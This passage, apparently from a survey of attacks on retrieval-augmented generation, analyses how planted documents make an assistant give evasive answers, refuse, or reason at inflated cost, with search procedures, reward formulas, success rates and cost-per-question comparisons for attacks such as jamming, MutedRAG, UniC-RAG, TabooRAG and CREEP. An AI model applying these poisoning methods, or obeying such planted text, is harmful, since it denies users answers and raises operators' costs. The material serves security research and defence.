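Here D is the distance between the response's score and 3.0, multiplied by 1.5 if the score is above 3.5. For example, a draft that leaves the ferry answer intact, with a score of 5.0, has a D of 3.0 and a fitness of 0.33. A draft that causes a refusal scoring 1.0 has a D of 2.0 and a fitness of 0.50. A draft that produces an evasive response scoring 2.8 has a D of only 0.2 and a fitness of 4.8, far higher than the other two.

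The evolutionary search keeps five drafts at a time, and a language model rewrites the best ones, combines them or corrects their faults. The search stops when a response scores within 0.1 of the target or after ten generations. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, it took 3.7 generations on average, or about two and a half minutes per question.

The published algorithm gives the generator each draft alone, without the clean documents. The attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for the system to index every draft, which was a problem with Shafran and colleagues' search. But the attacker needs direct access to the same model or a suitable surrogate.

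The evolutionary search helps less than its complexity might suggest. On HotpotQA, a single draft without evolution caused soft failures on 73% of questions, eight percentage points less than the full method.

### How often it worked

The main experiment used the GTR-base retriever and three small, old models. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Natural Questions: soft failures | Natural Questions: refusals | HotpotQA: soft failures | HotpotQA: refusals |
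|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 1% | 80% | 14% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88% | 2% | 82% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 0% | 82% | 4% |

On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, soft failures reached 94% to 98%, with no refusals.

Two precautions make these figures more convincing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues kept only questions on which the clean system scored at least 4.0, which excluded up to a third of the HotpotQA sample. They also let the retriever return six documents instead of five during attacks, so the attacker's document didn't push out a clean one.

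In the appendix's smaller tests on newer models, Llama 3 8B was about as vulnerable as the older models, with soft failures on 84% of Natural Questions and 79% of HotpotQA questions. The rates were much lower on Qwen2.5 7B (54% and 44%) and Qwen3 4B (53% and 41%).

The appendix also covers three proprietary models. Documents optimised directly against each model caused soft failures on 94% of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76% for GPT-4.1 mini and 58% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Documents written for Llama 2 7B, reused unchanged, still worked on 71%, 67% and 47% of questions respectively. They transferred far better than the gibberish blockers from the jamming study. However, the appendix doesn't identify the benchmark these questions came from, and all three models are cheaper, lighter ones from 2024 or 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current models.

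### When the search and the test share a judge

GPT-4.1 mini both guided the search and judged whether the attack had succeeded. This is a weakness, because a search that tries many drafts can find ones that exploit a quirk of the judge. A response might get a 3.0 from GPT-4.1 mini and still be useful to a person.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues checked this with four graduate students in language processing, who rated 50 responses per benchmark without knowing which documents were attacks. The students found slightly more soft failures than GPT-4.1 mini on Natural Questions (96.5% against 94%) and HotpotQA (91.8% against 90%), and slightly fewer on FiQA (94.5% against 96%). Their individual scores also correlated with the model's at about 0.8, so the high success rates are not just an artefact of one judge.

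Four language models judged responses on the same Natural Questions test. GPT-4.1 mini found soft failures in 91% of responses, Qwen3 235B in 89%, Llama 3 70B in 84% and GPT-4.1 in 81%. The search also used GPT-4.1 mini as its judge, so it may have adapted somewhat to that model. This effect is at most about ten percentage points, so it would explain only a small part of the measured failure rate.

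The students used the same scoring criteria as the model, so their ratings can't show whether the criteria are right. The score is defined using only the question and the response, with no reference answer, and it evidently rewards a definite answer more reliably than a correct one. In the paper's worked example, someone asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The clean system's answer, Bass Lake in California, scored a perfect 5.0, but the film was only shot there, and its story is set in Wisconsin.

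After the attack, the system still named Bass Lake but listed two other lakes as alternatives, cited a non-existent standards body, and advised consulting several sources. This response scored 2.8, a soft failure. Shafran and colleagues' judge would probably have counted it as an answer instead, because they told it to accept responses with doubts or caveats.

### Measuring inflated cost

An attacker can also leave the answer unchanged but make it more expensive to generate. Each token a language model generates takes computation. Reasoning models, which include most of the strongest current models, write out their reasoning before they answer. Users often can't see this reasoning, but whoever runs the application pays for it.

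Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured the increase with the token consumption ratio:

ratio = T* / T

T is the number of tokens the clean system generates for a question, including any reasoning, and T* is the number after the attack. If the ferry answer normally takes 500 tokens but 6,500 with a poisoned page in the prompt, the ratio T*/T is 13.

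A document that never reaches the prompt changes nothing, so the main results use a version weighted by the retrieval rate:

weighted ratio = retrieval rate × average ratio when retrieved + (1 − retrieval rate)

Their attack, CREEP, uses a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) to write the documents and improves it by reinforcement learning, in which documents that meet the attacker's aims earn higher rewards. The most expensive documents contained claims that contradicted the clean ones. These are the results for that version on 100 Natural Questions:

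| Model | Document retrieved | Retrieved and original answer kept | Retrieved and attack concealed | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 64% | 21% | 13.12 |
| Qwen-turbo | 92% | 77% | 57% | 2.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 58% | 43% | 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 44% | 29% | 1.90 |

The abstract pairs the 13.12 ratio with a success rate of over 90%, but the retrieval rate in the GPT-5 test was 85%. Removing the weighting by retrieval rate gives an average ratio of about 15 for the questions where GPT-5 received the document.

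GPT-5 is an outlier. Liu and colleagues explain that it usually answers briefly, but the contradictions make it reason at length. That is plausible, but the ratio also depends on how few tokens the clean system generates, and they don't report token counts in their main results.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) slowed down reasoning models by adding distracting problems to the text they read. Under attack, OpenAI's o1 generated 7,150 reasoning tokens on FreshQA and 7,440 on SQuAD. Without the attack, it generated 570 and 160, so the totals rose about 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD. For an operator worried about the bill, the number of extra tokens is more useful than the ratio, and it was similar on both benchmarks.

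### Why contradictions and distractions lengthen reasoning

Suppose one page gives the last ferry as 21:30 and another gives it as 20:45. A reasoning model may check whether one page is older, whether the times apply to different seasons, or whether one page covers only passenger boats. If the pages don't show which explanation is right, the model may return to one it has already rejected.

Reasoning models are prone to excessively long reasoning even without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of resource consumption attacks, notes that this sometimes happens with sums as simple as 2 + 3. According to research summarised in *Inducing Overthink* (2026), the models also tend to repeat the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary premise, instead of declining to answer.

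*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built around contradictions that cannot be resolved. The attack document makes an overall claim about how many of its statements are true, then presents evidence that fits a different number. With one such document per question, five commercial models generated 5 to 25 times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 went from 447 to 3,376 tokens on questions from HotpotQA, and Qwen-Plus from 2,252 to 55,665.

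These ratios are much higher than CREEP's for some models. DeepSeek-R1 reached about 21 on HotpotQA with CODE, compared with 1.90 on Natural Questions with CREEP. But the experiments differ in ways that favour CODE. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used questions with numerical answers that need several steps, tuned each document using the target model's token counts, and prompted the model to check the question against its own knowledge. Liu and colleagues prompted their system to answer in at most three sentences.

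Distraction, by contrast, adds work unrelated to the user's question. Kumar and colleagues hid a decoy problem in the text and gave the model a reason to solve it before answering. Across three models, a sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder, took about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps give a model more chances to find an error and go back.

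They placed the decoys directly in the material the model read, so they didn't test whether a retriever would find them. Liu and colleagues adapted two versions of the attack for RAG and tested this. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the adapted documents only 3% and 1% of the time, and token use barely changed. On HotpotQA, the retrieval rates were 42% and 14%. A decoy that works well on a page the model is certain to read may therefore be nearly useless in a large collection, unless the attacker also writes it to suit the question.

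### Do the answers stay intact?

Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack raises costs without degrading the integrity of the answer. Their results contradict this for the most expensive version. On GPT-5, the attack document was in the prompt for 85% of questions, and the system kept its original answer on 64%, so the answer changed in about a quarter of the cases where the document was retrieved. The share was over a third on Claude Sonnet 4 and nearly half on DeepSeek-R1.

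Half of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed, and the false claims in the document probably made some of them wrong. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the comparison is with the clean system's answers, and some answers might have changed if the clean system had run again. But these two explanations are unlikely to account for all the changes.

The attack was also conspicuous. A language model judged whether each response showed signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant material or odd formatting. On GPT-5, the attack was retrieved and went undetected on only 21% of questions, a quarter of those where it was retrieved.

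The way CREEP rewards documents may help explain this. During training, a retrieved document earns

reward = (purity + 0.3) × ratio

where purity is 1 if the answer survives and nothing looks suspicious, 0.5 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. A document that preserves the answer but leaves visible traces earns more than a perfectly clean one if it consumes over 1.6 times as many tokens. Even a document that fails on both counts comes out ahead if it consumes more than 4.3 times as many. The training therefore favours expensive documents over discreet ones once the difference in cost is large enough.

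A milder version left the choice of method to the writing model. On GPT-5, it multiplied token use by 7.55. The retriever returned its document for 82 of the 100 questions, and the original answer was unchanged on 77 of them. Concealment was also far better, at 68%. This is the study's best evidence that an attacker can inflate costs while leaving most answers unchanged. But the result depends on GPT-5, since the same version multiplied token use by only 1.03 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.18 on DeepSeek-R1.

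Kumar and colleagues' decoys did less damage to simple factual answers, probably because the decoys make no false claims about the subject. On FreshQA, accuracy went from 91% to 95% on o1, from 89% to 87% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 84% to 80% on GPT-5. Some drops were larger on harder questions. On murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning, Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini from 60% to 50%, although other models improved on some tasks. With about 50 questions per task, a few changed answers can noticeably shift these percentages. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites separate evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy when the material is distracting.

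In the CODE experiments, accuracy rose on every model. DeepSeek-R1 went from 50% to 75% on HotpotQA and GPT-5.1 from 72% to 81%. In the documents Zhang, Jia and colleagues built, one of the conflicting statements always contained the reference answer. The attack may well have confused the models, but it also gave them the correct answer, so the accuracy figures can't show that confusion is harmless.

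Wrong-answer attacks can also raise costs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the PoisonedRAG baseline increased Qwen-turbo's token use 1.66-fold on Natural Questions, 1.52-fold on HotpotQA and 1.53-fold on MS-MARCO. Before reinforcement learning, CREEP's contradictory documents increased token use 1.41- to 1.81-fold on Natural Questions. The similarity makes sense because both methods put a false claim next to a true one. However, PoisonedRAG changed the answer much more often. Its document was retrieved for 77% of questions, and the answer stayed the same on only 36% of questions.

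### Newer models and agents

The problem persists in better models. Kumar and colleagues updated their study in 2026 and found that Anthropic's Fable 5 generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 generated 3,600, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. These are totals under attack, so the Claude difference may partly reflect a newer model that reasons longer about everything. That explanation doesn't apply to the OpenAI models, which both used 560 tokens per question on FreshQA before the attack.

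Agents offer more room for waste because they take many steps and call other software. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) moved the attack from retrieved text to a malicious tool that draws an agent into long chains of calls. This raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that makes agents reason at length about material relevant to their task while still completing it correctly. Neither attack targets RAG in the narrow sense, but an agent that searches the web also reads pages written by strangers.

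### Availability, integrity or neither?

The ferry question has a known correct answer, 21:30, so it is a convenient test. Suppose that an attack produces one of these responses (the times and token ratios are invented):

| Response | Token ratio | Availability | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sources give 20:45, 21:30 and 22:00, so please check with the harbour" | 1 | Lost, because the visitor has no usable answer | Damaged, because two of the times are false |
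| 21:30 | 13 | Depends on the delay and the operator's budget | Intact |
| 20:45, which nobody chose | 13 | Depends on the delay and the operator's budget | Lost |
| 18:00, the attacker's choice | 1.7 | Largely intact | Lost, by knowledge poisoning |

Soft failure is an availability attack because the attacker wants the visitor to leave without an answer and doesn't care which false times appear. But it can harm integrity more than a plain "I don't know" does. A visitor who sees 22:00 on the list and takes a chance on it will miss the boat. The response also misrepresents the evidence by presenting an invented conflict as a real one, though the same hedged response would be accurate if the council's own pages disagreed.

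Inflated cost is harder to classify. If a visitor gets the right answer after a slightly longer wait and the operator can easily afford the extra tokens, the attack has harmed neither availability nor integrity in any practical sense. The harm is then mainly a higher bill for the operator. But the delay can become serious. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token response takes five seconds and a 6,500-token response takes more than a minute, by which time many visitors will have given up.

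Long responses can also slow the service for other people who share the same hardware. CREEP's results measure this risk only indirectly, through token counts. Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on a service, finding that their attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory in which the hardware stores a model's working state. *Clawdrain* (2026), another study of attacks on agents, notes that evaluations rarely measure resource use separately from whether the answer is correct and what the user can see. Filling in the table for a real attack would require those separate measurements.

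Many services cap the number of tokens a model may generate, and hidden reasoning often counts towards the cap. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attack can use up this allowance and leave the user with an incomplete or empty response. If the model is still comparing timetables when it reaches the limit, the visitor never sees the correct time, and the operator still pays for the reasoning.

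## How many documents, how many questions: cost and scope

Most of the attacks covered so far block one question at a time. That may be enough for someone hiding a single fact. A competitor who wants the council's whole assistant to fail would have to block hundreds of questions, so it matters how many documents the attacker needs for each one.

The effort an attack requires depends on how many documents the attacker adds per question, how many questions each document targets, how many queries the attacker sends to the target system during preparation, and how much the attacker must know about that system. An attack that is easy in one of these respects can be hard in another.

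The table below includes two kinds of attack not discussed earlier. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimised each document to target several questions. Trigger-based attacks target every question that contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger.

| Attack | Documents per question | Questions targeted per document | Queries to the target | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
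| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5 | 1 | None | The question |
| Jamming by embedded instruction | 1 | 1 | None | The question |
| Jamming by search | 1 | 1 | About 5,100 | The question |
| TabooRAG | 1 | 1 | None | The question |
| MutedRAG, black-box | 1 | 1 | None | The question |
| MutedRAG, white-box, on HotpotQA | 0.19 | 5.4 | None | The questions and the retriever's parameters |
| UniC-RAG | 0.2 | 5 | None | The questions and the retriever's parameters |
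| Trigger-based attacks | Depends on how many questions contain the trigger | Every question with the trigger | None | The trigger and the retriever's parameters |

### What one blocked question costs

The jamming search adds only one document to the knowledge base, but it takes by far the most work to prepare of any of the attacks. It averaged 160 rounds of 32 new candidates each, or 5,120 queries. On two GPUs, Shafran and colleagues needed about eight seconds per round for the 7-billion-parameter models, or 21 minutes per blocker, and 12 seconds per round for the 13-billion-parameter models, or 32 minutes. Since the search jammed only about half of the questions, each success took roughly 10,000 queries. The target system's operator pays for those responses and can find the same question thousands of times in the logs.

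Covering several wordings of a question would multiply the number of queries the attack needs. Shafran and colleagues suggest optimising one blocker against several phrasings at once, which would take about 25,600 queries for five phrasings. They did not test whether this works.

Adding more blockers for the same question made jamming less effective. One optimised blocker jammed 66% of questions on Llama 2 7B, 39% on Vicuna 7B and 47% on Mistral 7B. Three jammed 46%, 24% and 28%, respectively. Shafran and colleagues optimised each blocker separately, and they suggest that the blockers interfered with one another. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, succeeds more often as more of its documents reach the prompt. Its documents all support the same false answer, whereas each blocker's gibberish works only in the prompt it was optimised for.

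To compare attacks fairly, the cost has to include the failures:

documents per blocked question = documents added / (questions targeted × success rate)

Li and colleagues ran six attacks on the same Natural Questions sample with GPT-5.2 as the generator, and they also report the average number of model calls and tokens needed to prepare the documents for one question. The fourth column follows from the formula:

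| Attack | Documents per question | Success rate | Documents per blocked question | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 1 | 76.3% | 1.3 | 9 | 17,241 |
| AuthChain, aimed at refusal | 1 | 26.1% | 3.8 | 11 | 22,911 |
| Safety warning (white DoS) | 1 | 25.0% | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jamming by search | 1 | 21.5% | 4.7 | 3,913 | 3,529,464 |
| PoisonedRAG, aimed at refusal | 5 | 42.8% | 11.7 | 3 | 1,030 |
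| MutedRAG | 1 | 5.6% | 17.9 | 0 | 0 |

MutedRAG costs nothing to prepare, but an attacker would have to add about 18 documents for each question it blocks. PoisonedRAG has the second-highest success rate but needs the second-highest number of documents. TabooRAG needs the fewest documents, and the 17,000 tokens it uses cost very little. It calls only models the attacker chose, so the target's operator sees no sign of the attack until the document arrives.

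Each TabooRAG document serves one question, but the attacker can reuse approaches that worked before, which reduces the revision needed for later questions. With a library of these approaches, TabooRAG took an average of 7.3 rounds of revision per question, compared with 18.8 when Li and colleagues removed the library. A small library works nearly as well as a large one. The success rate was 74.1% with a fixed set of 20 approaches and 76.3% with a library that kept growing. A library that GPT-5.2 had built on HotpotQA also raised the success rates of five weaker attacking models on Natural Questions by 8 to 14 percentage points.

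Planting a wrong answer takes about as few documents. In its original tests on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG used 5 documents per question and succeeded 97% of the time, which works out to 5.2 documents per wrong answer. CorruptRAG used one document per question and succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, so it needed between 1.0 and 1.2. PoisonedRAG is also cheap to run. RAG Security Bench (Zhang et al.) estimates that running it on the benchmark's 100 questions from Natural Questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. Success depended on which model wrote the passages. Against a system using GPT-4o mini, passages by GPT-4o mini succeeded on 62% of questions, passages by GPT-4 on 79%, and passages by GPT-4.1 on 84%.

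The number of documents needed distinguishes availability attacks from knowledge poisoning only when an attacker wants to affect many questions rather than one.

### Why one refusal can cover many questions

To cause a wrong answer, the part of a poisoned document that influences the generator has to suit the question. For example, "18:00" works as a false answer to a question about the last ferry, but not to one about the price of a ticket. A refusal fits both questions, so an attacker who wants refusals can write that part once and reuse it for any question.

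The same is true of any output that doesn't depend on the question. Geng and colleagues used their shared documents to insert a malicious link into answers as well as to cause refusals. Some falsehoods can also affect several questions. A page claiming that the ferry service has closed would spoil answers about times, prices and parking. It would not affect a question about the lighthouse, but a document that causes refusals could.

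The retrieval part still has to reach the top-k for every targeted question. Geng and colleagues divide the questions into groups and, for each group C, look for the retrieval text r that maximises

(1/|C|) Σ Sim(E(r + g), E(q))

where the sum runs over the questions q in the group, g is the fixed text that influences the generator, and E is the retriever's embedding model. When Sim is the dot product, this average equals the document's dot product with the mean of the question embeddings, so the attacker is aiming at the middle of the group.

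Suppose a question about the last ferry has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and one about the first ferry has (0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0.7, 0.7), and a page with that embedding scores 0.98 against both. It scores only 0.14 against a question about fish soup with the embedding (0.8, −0.6). One document can therefore match several questions if their embeddings are close together.

Shafran and colleagues built each blocker for a single question, and the retriever never returned one for any other question in their sample. This doesn't show that a document built for several questions would fail. Each blocker began with a copy of its target question, which tied it to that question, and few of the 100 randomly chosen questions per benchmark would have been about the same subject.

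Even a document that starts with a copy of its target question can be retrieved for other questions on some benchmarks. Geng and colleagues took 500 questions from each benchmark, chose 100 at random, and added one document for each of the 100, with the question copied at the front as in jamming. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned these documents for 19.6% of the 500 questions, close to the 20% expected if each document reached only its own target. On HotpotQA, it returned them for 41.8%, or 209 questions, so at least 109 questions received a document meant for a different one.

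### Sharing documents among questions

Suo and colleagues tested sharing one document among several questions with the white-box version of MutedRAG. They embed all the target questions with the retriever's own model and compare every pair. They group the first question with every unassigned question whose similarity to it is at least 0.95, then repeat with the next unassigned question. Each group gets one document. The document opens with the group's central question, which they revise to raise its average similarity to the whole group while keeping the text fairly natural.

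On HotpotQA, this produced 785 documents for 4,232 questions, or 5.4 questions per document. The next table compares this with one document per question. The generator is GPT-4, and the counts follow from the published success rates:

| Benchmark | Method | Documents added | Questions blocked | Documents per blocked question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | One per question | 4,232 | 3,356 | 1.26 |
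| HotpotQA | Shared | 785 | 3,341 | 0.23 |
| Natural Questions | One per question | 2,995 | 761 | 3.94 |
| Natural Questions | Shared | 1,467 | 898 | 1.63 |
| MS-MARCO | One per question | 6,070 | 1,493 | 4.07 |
| MS-MARCO | Shared | 2,490 | 1,135 | 2.19 |

On HotpotQA, sharing documents across questions blocks nearly as many questions as not sharing them, with less than a fifth of the documents. Suo and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack needs less than one document per target question. This is true on all three benchmarks, but only because the count includes target questions that the system still answered. The attacker needed 1.6 documents per blocked question on Natural Questions and 2.2 on MS-MARCO.

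Sharing documents still looks almost twice as efficient as using separate ones on MS-MARCO, but little of that advantage comes from documents serving several questions. The published rates imply that the retriever returned a shared document for about 2,616 of the 6,070 questions, or 1.05 questions per document, compared with 1.4 on Natural Questions and 5.3 on HotpotQA. The attack used fewer documents on MS-MARCO mainly because it didn't reach most of the questions. GPT-4 failed to answer more often when it received a shared document (43%, against 30% for a separate one). This may be because a document that isn't an exact match gets retrieved mostly where the clean documents are weak, and those questions are easier to block.

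UniC-RAG keeps its groups of questions the same size, which makes it more likely that one document can serve several questions. Its documents all contain the same injected instruction. With 100 documents for 500 HotpotQA questions and Llama 3 8B as the generator, it caused refusals on 85% to 86% of the questions, depending on the wording of the instruction. This is 0.23 documents per blocked question, the same as MutedRAG on that benchmark.

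Geng and colleagues report their refusal results only for HotpotQA, but their link-insertion tests cover four collections, including one of 47.8 million Wikipedia passages. They compared 100 shared documents with 500 separate ones built on the jamming design:

| Collection | 100 shared documents | 500 separate documents |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| Natural Questions | 82.2% | 97.2% |
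| MS-MARCO | 73.2% | 84.0% |
| Wikipedia | 68.2% | 93.2% |

The paper's description of the two as comparable is generous for Wikipedia, where sharing documents lost 25 percentage points. Still, sharing required only a fifth as many documents, and an attacker who can add only 100 would clearly do better to share them.

HotpotQA is a poor benchmark for judging how many questions a poisoned document can be retrieved for, because almost any question-like document seems to be retrieved for many of them. When Geng and colleagues grouped questions at random, regardless of subject, the retriever still returned a poisoned document for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 72.2% on Natural Questions and 61.2% on MS-MARCO. This may be because each HotpotQA question draws on two articles, so a clean passage matches only part of the question and is easier to outrank. UniC-RAG and MutedRAG were both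 tested mainly with Contriever and the dot product, which lets an attacker raise a document's score by making its embedding vector longer.

Sharing documents across questions has limits even on HotpotQA. An ordinary clustering method left two groups with a total of 54 questions. Geng and colleagues added only the two documents for those groups, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of the questions, or about 28. An attacker seeking general disruption might prefer this to a higher success rate on fewer questions, but someone hiding a particular fact would not, because the attack failed on nearly half the questions.

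Describing these attacks as a small percentage of the knowledge base can make them sound less noticeable than they are. The 785 shared documents in Suo and colleagues' HotpotQA test were 0.015% of 5.2 million texts, but they would far outnumber the genuine pages on the council's site.

Shafran and colleagues leave open whether a single blocker could jam a whole class of questions. UniC-RAG and MutedRAG cover a class with many documents, each targeting a small group of questions. Both use instructions as the shared text, which may work less well on newer models. GPT-5.2 ignored nearly all of MutedRAG's documents in Li and colleagues' tests, and the seven generators on which Geng and colleagues tested UniC-RAG all date from 2024 or earlier. TabooRAG did much better on GPT-5.2, but its text describes an invented risk that fits the subject of one question, so making the text more general could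 make it less convincing. The safety-warning attack might be an exception, because a claim that the evidence is unreliable could apply to almost any subject. However, its published version repeats the question and adapts the warning to it.

### Blocking every question that contains a term

With a trigger, the attacker doesn't have to list the questions. If the trigger is "ferry", the attacker optimises documents so that the retriever returns them for any question containing that word but not for others. A person hiding a criminal record could use their own name as the trigger, without having to predict how an employer would phrase the question.

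RAG Security Bench tests three such attacks, all aimed at causing refusals. In Phantom and BadRAG, the attacker chooses the trigger first and optimises the document around it. In AgentPoison, designed for attacking AI agents, the attacker optimises the trigger itself. In the benchmark, all three attackers know the retriever's parameters but not the generator's, and AgentPoison's attacker also knows the contents of the knowledge base. In the original version of Phantom, the attacker also had access to the generator's internals. However, Shafran and colleagues note that a direct instruction is enough to cause denial of service, without any text tuned to the generator.

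On Natural Questions, Phantom blocked no questions, BadRAG blocked 35% and AgentPoison blocked 99%. Almost all of this difference came from retrieval. Zhang and colleagues measured retrieval with F1, which combines the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that are retrieved. F1 was 0.00 for Phantom, 0.37 for BadRAG and 1.00 for AgentPoison, close to each attack's success rate.

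The benchmark ranks documents by cosine similarity, which explains most of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the dot product, Phantom's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 0% to 97% and BadRAG's from 35% to 81%. The results on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO were similar. The attack documents had apparently relied on having long embedding vectors, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. Phantom's 0% is therefore accurate for retrievers that use cosine similarity but very misleading for those that use the dot product.

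AgentPoison succeeds under cosine similarity probably because its attacker can pick a trigger that moves questions to an unusual part of the embedding space, where few clean documents compete. But visitors may never type a string that an algorithm selected, whereas they will type "ferry" without any encouragement. The researchers themselves added the triggers to the test questions, so the 99% applies only to questions that already contain the trigger, and an attacker who can't influence what people ask might block nothing.

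Even without poisoning, adding the triggers often made the model reply "I don't know", so Zhang and colleagues had to select questions that it still answered. The success rates therefore exclude refusals that an unusual trigger can cause on its own.

Even AgentPoison did badly when the knowledge base repeated the correct answer. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 99% to 5% when Zhang and colleagues added five supporting texts per question, and to 3% with thirty. The test was hard for the attacker because each added text began with a copy of the question, which made it unusually easy to retrieve. Few ordinary web pages other than FAQ pages are written that way.

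## How researchers classify RAG attacks by target

The word "target" has four common meanings in research on RAG attacks. Suppose an attacker adds a page to an island council's website so that the council's assistant refuses to say when the last ferry leaves. The target may be the security property that the attack harms (availability), the output the attacker wants (a refusal), the component the attacker interferes with (the knowledge base), or the set of questions affected (only the one about the last ferry).

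Most published schemes use more than one of these meanings, and few distinguish them. One paper may therefore call an attack "targeted" while another calls the same attack "untargeted". A scheme may classify a blocker document as a threat to availability or to accuracy, or leave it out.

### The output the attacker wants

Li and colleagues, who built TabooRAG, have the simplest scheme. They divide earlier attacks into misleading attacks, which aim for a specific incorrect answer, and blocking attacks, which aim for a refusal of a harmless question. They class PoisonedRAG and AuthChain as misleading, and the jamming search, MutedRAG and SafeRAG's safety warning as blocking. A fluent reply that omits the requested information, such as a ferry time, would probably count as neither.

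In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues sort 13 attacks into three classes. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a chosen response to a particular question, such as "Tim Cook" when a user asks who heads OpenAI. In denial of service, the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer. In trigger-based denial of service, the attacker wants it to refuse whenever a question contains a chosen phrase, such as "OpenAI". Seven of the attacks are targeted poisoning, and each of the other classes has three. All three plain denial-of-service attacks come from the jamming study, which is the work of a single team.

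Zhang and colleagues describe the three classes as escalating from explicit manipulation to more systematic disruption. This fits attacks that use a trigger, which can reach more questions than a fixed list can. But their formal definitions of targeted poisoning and plain denial of service both start from a list of questions that the attacker picked, so neither class covers a wider range of questions than the other, and "targeted" must refer to the chosen answer.

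The scheme first divides attacks by the output they cause, then subdivides only the refusals by the questions affected. It therefore has no class for attacks that spread a falsehood across a whole topic. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, Topic-FlipRAG, which shifts the stance of a system's answers on a topic without needing to know the exact questions.

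Liang and colleagues use four tasks in SafeRAG: noise, conflict, toxicity and denial of service. A denial-of-service attack makes the system refuse to answer even though the evidence is available. For the toxicity task, annotators insert a disguised advertisement into a genuine passage, hoping the system will repeat it. For the conflict task, they change a genuine passage just enough to contradict the original.

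In the noise task, Liang and colleagues take one statement that answers part of a question and have a language model write ten different passages from it. These passages don't need to contain anything false, but they can crowd out the ones with the rest of the answer. Of all the classes in these schemes, this one best fits the business owner who wants bad reviews left out of a summary.

The "noise" and "conflict" classes describe the planted text, while "denial of service" describes the system's response. Liang and colleagues put PoisonedRAG under conflict, because its documents contradict the clean ones, and the jamming study under denial of service. They also note that conflicting passages can make responses vague as well as incorrect, so the conflict class can include both attacks that cause evasive answers and attacks that cause a wrong answer the attacker chose.

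### The questions affected

In another survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) call an attack targeted if it aims at specific questions or topics, and untargeted if it makes the system less reliable across a wide range of questions. They classify UniC-RAG as untargeted because each of its documents covers several questions. But Geng and colleagues, who designed UniC-RAG, chose both the questions and the output in advance, so it is as targeted as PoisonedRAG in Zhang and colleagues' sense of the word.

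Xu and colleagues separately label attacks by the range of questions they target. In a fixed-target attack, the attacker knows a finite set of questions beforehand. In an aggregate attack, the attacker wants to affect future questions that nobody can list, for example by making the system refuse anything about a chosen person or topic. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 are aggregate, although some of these try to extract as much as possible from a private collection. Only one of the 15 evaluation studies centres on aggregate attacks, so evaluations provide little evidence about attacks that make a system refuse every question on a topic.

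Arzanipour and colleagues use "trigger" in two ways. Their general definition of poisoning calls the attacked question a "trigger query", even if it is one known question. Their definition of trigger-based poisoning uses a set of trigger tokens (common words associated with the attacker's subject) and covers every question that contains at least one of them, which may be thousands of questions.

### The component attacked

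Xu and colleagues identify four attack surfaces. An attacker can plant documents before retrieval, manipulate the retrieval step, exploit the text that the generator reads, or extract protected documents. They assign each paper to the earliest point where its attack acts. Jamming and MutedRAG both make the generator refuse to answer, but the attacker has to add a document first, so Xu and colleagues put both under knowledge poisoning, along with PoisonedRAG.

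This rule puts 42 of the 64 attack papers on the same surface. The main surface is the text the generator reads in only one paper, Greshake and colleagues' study of indirect prompt injection, although MutedRAG also depends on instructions hidden in that text. The surface label shows where an operator could intervene, but it doesn't distinguish a blocker from a false ferry page.

Arzanipour and colleagues divide attackers into observers, who can only query the system, and insiders, who can inspect its internals. They call each kind "aware" if the attacker knows some of the training data or stored documents, and "unaware" otherwise. These four types don't specify whether the attacker can add documents, which poisoning requires. Li and colleagues' attacker adds one document and never queries the target, so it fits none of the types, since even the weakest can submit queries. Tran and colleagues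 avoid part of this problem by describing access to the collection separately from access to the retriever and generator. Their attacker can insert documents but can't read or delete existing ones.

Papers also use "poisoning" for attacks on different components. Arzanipour and colleagues use "data poisoning" for adding documents to the knowledge base. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses it for tampering with training data. It associates indirect prompt injection with control over the documents a system reads at question time. A reader who looks up "data poisoning" in the taxonomy to learn about blocker documents will find a different attack.

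### The security property harmed

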